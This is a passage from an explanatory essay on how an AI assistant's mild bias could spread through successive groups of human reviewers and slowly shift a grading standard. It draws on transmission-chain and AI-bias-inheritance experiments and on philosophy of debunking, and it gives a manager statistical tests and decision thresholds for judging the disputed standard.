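Psychologists tested this prediction with 288 students in 32 chains of nine. Each student learned how the length of one bar related to the length of another, and their answers were used to teach the next student. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. In 28 of the chains, the answers settled on a rising line, which is what people tend to expect. If most people assume that a long reference list means careful work, successive groups of reviewers could drift toward that view even if the first group had learned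 to check every source. A change in the reviewers' standard since the first group therefore does not prove that an assistant caused it.

### How reasons spread and sources disappear

A sound argument can stay persuasive as it passes through a long chain of people. Claidière and colleagues gave the Linda puzzle to 423 people in chains of eight generations. Each person after the first generation answered the puzzle, read an argument for the right answer from someone in the previous generation, answered again, and wrote their own argument. The arguments were as persuasive in the last generations as in the early ones. However, the researchers passed on only complete arguments written by people who had changed their minds, so the experiment doesn't show how often a good argument would survive a long chain.

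A simulation in the same paper followed every argument, good or bad. In each generation of 1,000 people, 10% found the right argument on their own. Each of the others met one argument from the previous generation and, if it was right, had a 90% chance of adopting it and passing it on. Even with such effective transmission, the share of people with the right argument settled at only about 53%:

0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.53

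When people saw three arguments instead of one, a 50% chance of adopting the right one was enough to keep the share at about half. New reviewers should therefore learn from several trainers, but this helps only if the trainers did not all get their views from the same assistant.

People can also complete an argument when they hear only part of it. In another experiment, some participants read only a fragment, such as the remark that Linda's marital status makes no difference. Fragments persuaded 22% of those who had started with the usual wrong answer, compared with 50% for complete arguments. But of the 26 people whom a fragment persuaded, 18 then wrote a complete argument. A reviewer who hears only "check the sources" could also work out a good reason for it. The puzzle has one right answer, so anyone who reconstructs a valid argument gets it right. But reviewers can find plausible reasons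 for weighing sourcing heavily or lightly, so a reason they supply afterwards is weaker evidence that they are right.

They may also leave out where the standard came from. When Claidière and colleagues told people the right answer without an argument, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it. None of these 22 people mentioned the experimenters when they justified the answer. In a further test, participants read "The experimenters told us that was the right answer", presented as another person's argument. Only 4 of 28 changed their minds, and only one repeated the appeal to authority.

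Mercier et al. (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, found a similar pattern in a perceptual task with people from the US and Japan. Most participants adopted an expert's answer after seeing first-hand evidence that they should defer to the expert, but only a minority mentioned the expertise when passing the answer on. In a second experiment, people who only read about the expert's competence deferred significantly less. So even if the first group has good reason to trust a source, the next group may receive the conclusion without the track record that justified it.

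How much other people's opinions influence someone seems to depend on the task. Claidière and colleagues told some participants, without giving any argument, that 45 of 50 earlier people had chosen the right answer to the Linda puzzle. None of those who had started with the usual wrong answer switched. People judging the moving light followed others much more readily, presumably because they had nothing else to base their answers on. Deciding how much weight sourcing deserves falls somewhere between these two tasks, since reviewers can reason about it but cannot prove an answer.

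### When an AI system is part of the chain

People can keep making an AI system's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave good advice on most samples but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. People using the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. When the first group then worked without the AI, the figures were 18% and 5%. The gap between the groups fell from 29 points to 13, so about 45% of the bias remained.

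In the next experiment, people's error rate hardly fell when they stopped receiving the AI's advice, from 37% to 33%. Another group practised alone first, but this gave no clear protection, and their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI began to advise them. In both experiments, people who had used the AI also tended to apply its mistaken label to new samples that were half dark and half light, on which it had never advised them. Many had noticed that the AI made mistakes, including 58% of those who used it in the earlier experiment.

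These effects appeared within one session, in a task with no real patients, and nobody trained a successor. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues, who reported the case, believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. A single case can't rule out other causes, but it shows how an AI system could pass on a standard that nobody stated.

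The 2026 paper also tested whether warnings help. In its first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. The groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical samples with the AI, and 7%, 13% and 19% after it was removed. The differences after removal were not statistically significant, so this experiment gives stronger evidence that a warning reduces reliance on an AI than that it stops people from keeping the AI's bias. In the second experiment, a general warning reduced the inherited bias. In the third, people who were warned still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

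The influence can also run in a loop, from people to an AI system and back. Vicente and Matute cite Glickman and Sharot (2024) on the risk that using AI will strengthen people's existing biases or give them new ones. A loop can amplify a bias if the AI system turns a tendency into a rule. In the reviewer example, approval of flawed summaries rose from 40% to 60% over the three months. Suppose a developer trains a model to give whichever verdict is more likely, and the model can't tell one flawed summary from another. It would reject every flawed summary if trained on the early grades and approve every one if trained on the later grades. A model that reported the probability of approval would not exaggerate the change this way.

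If that model then trains the next reviewers, and their grades train the next model, close agreement between people and model is weak evidence that either is right. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, similarly warns that using LLMs to evaluate LLMs in successive rounds can add uncertainty unless human judgments or results on the task itself anchor the process.

### Small steps that add up

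Suppose the organisation replaces all 40 reviewers at regular intervals. Each new group inherits 80% of the existing shift toward sourcing, and a mildly biased assistant adds 2 points on the 0-to-100 scale:

new total = 0.8 × previous total + 2

| Group | Total shift from the original standard | Change from the previous group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
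| 10 | 8.9 | 0.3 |

The total shift approaches 10 points, where each group loses as much of the old shift as the assistant adds. A check that looks only for changes of more than 4 points between groups would never flag anything. The changes also keep shrinking, so the standard would seem to be stabilizing just as it approached its greatest distance from the original.

In general, if each group inherits a share r of the existing shift and adds a points, the total tends to:

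a ÷ (1 − r)

If each group adds 2 new points of shift, the total approaches 4 points when groups inherit half of the previous group's shift and 20 points when they inherit 90%. If they inherit all of it, the total grows until it reaches the end of the scale. A check set at 4 new points per group therefore allows a total of up to 20 points when groups inherit 80%.

The inherited share is the hardest figure to estimate. In MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, the excess over the normal estimate shrank at a rate that implies about 88% inheritance per round for the milder norm and 77% for the more extreme one. Only one member in four changed each round, so a completely new team might inherit less. But if an AI system exaggerated the existing shift by 20% before passing it on, the effective share would rise from 80% to 96%, and the limit would rise from 10 points to 50.

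If the organisation removed the assistant once the shift had reached 10 points, the shift would shrink only gradually, to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 points in the next four groups. Everyone in those groups would have learned the standard from colleagues, so checking their messages for the assistant's influence would find nothing.

Real measurements are also noisy. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier examples, the difference between the averages of two groups of 40 has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The check would flag the first group's change 27% of the time and the tenth group's 13% of the time, but it would also flag a change 12% of the time when nothing had changed. Comparing the newest group with the original standard works much better, because a total shift of 10 points would be statistically significant in about 85% of comparisons.

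### Going back to the first group

The manager should therefore keep the first group's ratings and its grades on the anchor items, and compare every later group with those as well as with the group before it. The baseline must come from before the assistant arrived, because grades from the end of the three months would already reflect the first shift.

The original anchors should be kept out of training material. Newcomers who are taught with them may remember the right grades without sharing the standard behind them, and an AI system trained on them could pass the answers on. Old anchors may also stop resembling current summaries, so the manager should add new ones while keeping some of the originals in every round.

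A difference from the first group may be an improvement, because later reviewers may have found useful criteria that the first group lacked. If the newest group gives more weight to sourcing and catches more of the planted errors, the manager has a reason to keep the change. A parallel group that never uses the assistant and never learns from anyone who has would show how far the standard drifts without it.

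The second remedy is to trace each criterion to the reason first given for it. Interviewing the newest reviewers will probably not reveal where a criterion came from, since people tend not to mention the authority that persuaded them. The organisation needs a dated record of who or what introduced each criterion, the reason given, and when later reasons appeared. For AI systems, the record should also include whose grades each system learned from, so that nobody mistakes a model's agreement with its trainers for an independent opinion.

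Suppose the record shows that "check the sources" first appeared in the assistant's messages without explanation, and that a reason for it, that sources let readers check claims, entered the training notes two months later. Then this reason probably did not produce the original shift. It may still be a good reason, and the manager should test it as if someone had just proposed it. The manager should also compare it with the criterion as reviewers now apply it. Letting readers check claims is a reason to value sources that support those claims, but not to reward a long list. If the training notes now recommend "at least ten references", this reason doesn't justify the current rule.

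The manager can also have some newcomers learn the standard without the current reviewers. Half of the next 40 recruits, chosen by lot, would train with the current reviewers as usual. The other half would learn from the original guidelines and any evidence that has since survived testing. If the first half then gives sourcing 10 points more weight than the second half, the usual training has passed on something that the tested evidence does not support. With 20 people in each half, the manager would detect a difference of that size only a little more than half the time, so it would be better to combine the results from several intakes.

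## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

The manager of the 40 reviewers has four results to combine. On the anchor summaries, the reviewers became more lenient but no better at telling sound summaries from flawed ones. In the four-group experiment, the argument for sourcing accounted for 42% of the movement. The assistant could move people 14 points toward the better of two standards and 12 points toward the worse. When reviewers learned that their reason for valuing sourcing was false, they kept 12 of the 20 points they had moved.

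These results measure different things, so it would be a mistake to count how many look bad. The four-group experiment and the withdrawal test concern what moved people. The comparison of two standards concerns whether the assistant's persuasion favours better conclusions, and the anchors concern the quality of the grading. The first two results also overlap, because the 20 points in the withdrawal test come from one of the groups in the four-group experiment. If that group happened to contain unusually impressionable people, both results would be off.

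The table shows what each test would typically find in five cases.

| Reading | Argument's share of the movement | Ratings after the reason fails | Persuasion toward better and worse standards | Discrimination on anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced by sound argument | Most | Fall to the level of people who never heard the argument | Clearly stronger toward better ones | Improves |
| Argued into error | Most | Fall to the level of people who never heard the argument | About equal | Flat or worse |
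| Swayed toward a standard that happens to be better | Little | Barely change | About equal | Improves |
| Swayed toward a worse standard | Little | Barely change | About equal | Gets worse |
| Undetermined | Near half, or too imprecise to tell | Fall partway | Gap too small to measure | No clear change |

Real results may not fit any row. Arguments may have caused most of the movement, and grading may have improved, even though the assistant argued equally well for worse standards. In that case, the reviewers were lucky that the assistant was arguing for better ones. An imprecise result belongs in the bottom row even when its average matches another row. The 2-point gap between 14 and 12, for example, has an interval from −2 to 6, so it is compatible with either no truth advantage or a moderate one.

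### The verdict on the reviewers

The best reading is that something other than the argument probably produced most of the shift, and that nobody yet knows whether the new standard is better.

With 100 people in each of the four groups, the argument's share could be anywhere from 30% to 53%. If the manager had no view beforehand, the share is about 90% likely to be below half. But that estimate comes from new reviewers. For the original 40, who used the assistant for three months, a manager might reasonably be only two-thirds sure that the share is below half, a figure based on judgment rather than on any test.

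The 12 surviving points add little to this, because the correction also lowered the ratings of people who had never heard the argument.

The anchors give firmer evidence that the reviewers did not become much better at their job. Discrimination fell by 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.10. A fall of that size would be about 28 times less likely if discrimination had really improved by 0.2 than if it had not changed. It would be only about three times less likely if the real improvement were 0.1, so a small gain remains possible.

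This result can't settle whether sourcing deserves more weight. Thorough sourcing is equally common among sound and flawed anchors, so the anchors can show whether reviewers use sources to find errors, but not whether well-sourced summaries are more reliable in ordinary work. The editor checked that in the withdrawal test and found that well-sourced summaries contained no fewer errors. The main factual reason for the new standard has therefore failed. Another reason, that sources help readers catch errors, remains untested.

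The most useful next test is of the remaining reason, that sources help readers catch errors. If readers who receive sources catch clearly more errors than readers who don't, the organisation should give sourcing more weight, whatever first caused the reviewers to do so. If the assistant turned out to have a good record of judging what sourcing contributes, it would have been reasonable for the reviewers to follow its recommendation, and the interpretation of the cause would change.

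A larger truth advantage would help only modestly. Suppose the assistant had moved people 14 points toward the better standard and 4 toward the worse one. Learning that a reviewer had moved at least 10 points toward a standard would then multiply the odds that that standard is the better one by about 1.8, compared with 1.1 with the actual result.

### A bad cause does not make a belief false

A supporter of the new standard could accept all this and reply that it doesn't matter, because a belief with a bad cause may still be true. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* describes a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty. She ignores them and believes it because a coin came up heads. The defendant is in fact guilty. Reviewers who came to value sourcing because of a slogan could likewise have had good reasons available that played no part in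 their change of mind.

Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant influences, meaning influences on a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. A standard example comes from G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, which are not. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen realised that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that this was no reason to think it sound.

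Such influences are too common to discredit every belief they affect. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* gives the example of someone who would have believed the earth is flat if flat-earthers had raised them. That doesn't undermine their actual belief that it is round.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case in which he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. This memory both explains and supports the belief. The worrying cases are those in which the explanation doesn't support the belief. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reports that White thinks such cases worry us only because they reveal something else, such as disagreement among equally capable people. White also distrusts the demand that people find independent evidence for the reliability of their own reasoning. Nobody could meet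 that demand for all their beliefs at once, so it leads to general scepticism.

#### Breaking a standard and acquiring a new one

Elga (2008) holds in *Lucky to be rational* that an irrelevant influence should reduce people's confidence only if it may have made them violate their own standards of reasoning. His example is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair her reasoning while leaving her feeling confident. She should trust her calculation much less, even if she did it perfectly.

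By contrast, if Oxford and Harvard teach different standards and each student applies them correctly, Elga thinks the student has no special reason for doubt. He grants that the thought is unsettling, but attributes this to a general sceptical worry that applies to every standard.

On Elga's view, reviewers who believe that only relevant sources matter but give credit for long lists should lose confidence, because they have broken their own standard. The manager is concerned about reviewers who have come to value long lists and reward them consistently. These reviewers are following their own standard, so on Elga's view they would have no such reason to lose confidence.

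Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, argues that Elga overlooks the need to explain why a standard would be right. He imagines two situations in which he believes God gave him his standards. In the first, God chose the correct ones, and in the second, God flipped coins to pick among many consistent sets. He has no independent evidence in either situation, but the second is much more unsettling because nothing explains why his standards would be correct. Schechter concludes that people in the second situation should usually become less confident, even if they have followed their own standards faithfully.

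The reviewers' case is close to the coin-flip version. The assistant's preference for sourcing helps explain their standard, but nothing so far explains why that preference would be correct.

Vavova also discusses Miriam Schoenfield's view that irrelevant influences are generally harmless when the same evidence allows more than one rational answer to a question. How much weight sourcing deserves may be such a question. But Schoenfield thinks Cohen should still worry, because the view he acquired at Oxford may conflict with his other beliefs and standards.

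The blog Rationally Speaking (2013) reports that Elga takes a similar view of preferences. A suspicious source is not itself a reason to reconsider a preference, but it often comes with one, such as a conflict with something the person cares about more. Someone who enjoys wearing flashy outfits may care more about avoiding embarrassment. The reviewers said they valued sourcing because it meant fewer errors. If they care most about avoiding errors, the editor's finding gives them a reason to reconsider, regardless of where the standard came from.

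#### When to take a fresh look

Vavova's own answer depends on whether people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. In her main example, volunteers read data on pet therapy and find the case for it compelling. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden images to bias half of the volunteers toward one reading, and won't say which half. A volunteer can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work, so they must have been in the unbiased half, because that reply relies on the judgment in question. They have to set aside both the belief and the arguments for it, and ask how likely they are to be mistaken.

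This is a weaker requirement than the one White distrusts. Vavova asks people to adjust their confidence if they find positive evidence of error, but not to prove that they are reliable before they believe anything. A mere possibility of error requires no adjustment. The size of the adjustment depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm the influence did.

The reviewers have some evidence of this kind. The results of the four-group experiment and the comparison of two standards don't depend on any assumption about how much sourcing should count, so a reviewer can't rebut them by pointing out that sources are useful. But the evidence is weaker than in the pet therapy case, because part of the shift depended on the argument.

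Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, thinks that in such intermediate cases a worrying influence can justify rechecking a belief without requiring anyone to drop it. In one example, a historian named Jane learns that someone has planted forged documents in one of the 800 libraries in her city. This is a good reason to telephone the library whose documents she used, but not enough to make her give up a conclusion based on them. She would have much stronger reason to doubt it if she then learned that forgeries had replaced more than 90% of that library's historical documents before she started.

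The agreement of 40 reviewers would have been a reason to give sourcing more weight if good arguments had produced it. Because something else did, the supporter of the new standard can't rely on that agreement, and the organisation should reassess the standard using whatever other evidence there is.

The manager's own view needs the same scrutiny. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) calls it "debunking" to reject what people report by attributing a bias to them, and examines how often this can justify keeping one's own belief when others disagree. A manager who prefers short summaries could easily find a bias in reviewers who want more references. Nobody has tested whether the old standard itself came from arguments or habit.

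Being persuaded by reasons doesn't guarantee that reviewers adopt a good standard, either. Suppose that sourcing has no effect on accuracy and that 30% of all summaries contain an error. If the reviewers compare 50 well-sourced summaries with 50 thinly sourced ones, the well-sourced ones will look at least 10 percentage points more accurate about 16% of the time, just by chance. All 40 reviewers could study the same sample, reason about it carefully and wrongly conclude that sourcing matters. They would pass a test of whether reasons changed their minds, and only further data would reveal the error.

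### What to do with the disputed standard

For the fresh look, the manager needs people who have never used the assistant or learned from anyone who has. They should read the editor's findings and every reason for and against giving sourcing more weight, in plain wording and random order. They should not know who proposed each reason or what the 40 reviewers now think, and they should write down their ratings before discussing them. The argument-only group can't serve as this panel because its members read only one side. The panel may have its own biases, such as finding long reference lists reassuring, so the manager should also check its verdict against results.

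To compare the new standard with the old one, some people should continue to grade by the old one. The original reviewers can't return to it at will, so this group should consist of people who learned from the original guidelines and never used the assistant. Both groups can grade the same summaries, and the editor can examine only those on which they disagree, since the choice of standard doesn't affect the rest. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 summaries, and the new standard is right about 62 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the disputed summaries would be about 52% to 71%, which would be reasonable evidence in its favour.

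The manager should first adjust the cutoffs so that both groups approve the same share of summaries. Otherwise, most disagreements might arise only because the original reviewers are more lenient.

Giving each group separate work and waiting for later corrections would be much slower. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 10% to 7%, the organisation would need about 1,350 approved summaries from each group.

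Meanwhile, the organisation should suspend only the disputed criterion, which it can do by setting the weight of sourcing back to its original value. It can keep the rest of the reviewers' judgments, including any useful criteria they have discovered. It should also keep checking whether each source supports its claim, because the editor found that this catches more planted errors than counting references does. The developer can exclude from training any pair of answers that the old and new weights would rank differently.

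Suspending the criterion won't correct the reviewers' leniency, which affects every summary. If reviewers give graded ratings, the manager can raise the rating required for approval. Restoring the original cutoff would reduce approvals to about 79% of sound anchors and 41% of flawed ones, close to the original 80% and 40%. But the more lenient cutoff may be right if the AI system has improved.

### Which mistake costs more

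The manager can make two mistakes, keeping a corrupted standard or discarding a real improvement. Let K be the cost of keeping a standard that is worse than the old one, and D the cost of discarding one that is better. If p is the probability that the new standard is better, keeping it has the lower expected cost when:

p > K ÷ (K + D)

If keeping a corrupted standard is as bad as discarding an improved one, keeping the new standard requires a better than even chance that it is an improvement. If keeping a corrupted standard is three times as bad, the required chance rises to 75%, and if it is nine times as bad, to 90%.

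The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the organisation will use the grades for. Training is hard to undo, because later reviewers and systems may inherit the standard. But an organisation that leaves a good criterion out of one round of training can add it to the next. The burden of proof for training should therefore fall on the new standard, though this doesn't mean that the old standard is more likely to be right.

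For daily approvals, however, a return to thinner sourcing could do more harm than a few unnecessary references if readers rely on sources to check claims before acting on them. Suppose the editor's finding leads the manager to put the chance that the new standard is better at 45%. That is well below the 75% needed for training if K is three times D. But if D is twice K for daily approvals, the threshold for approvals is only 33%, so it makes sense to keep the new standard for approvals and exclude it from training.

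The same figures give an upper limit on what further testing is worth. For training, keeping the standard has an expected loss of 0.55 × 3 = 1.65, measured in units of D, and discarding it has an expected loss of 0.45. A test that always gave the right answer would avoid the 0.45 loss from discarding, so the organisation should not spend more than that on any test.

If nobody ever runs the tests, a suspension discards the new standard by default. The manager should therefore set a date for the decision and write down in advance which results would restore the standard.
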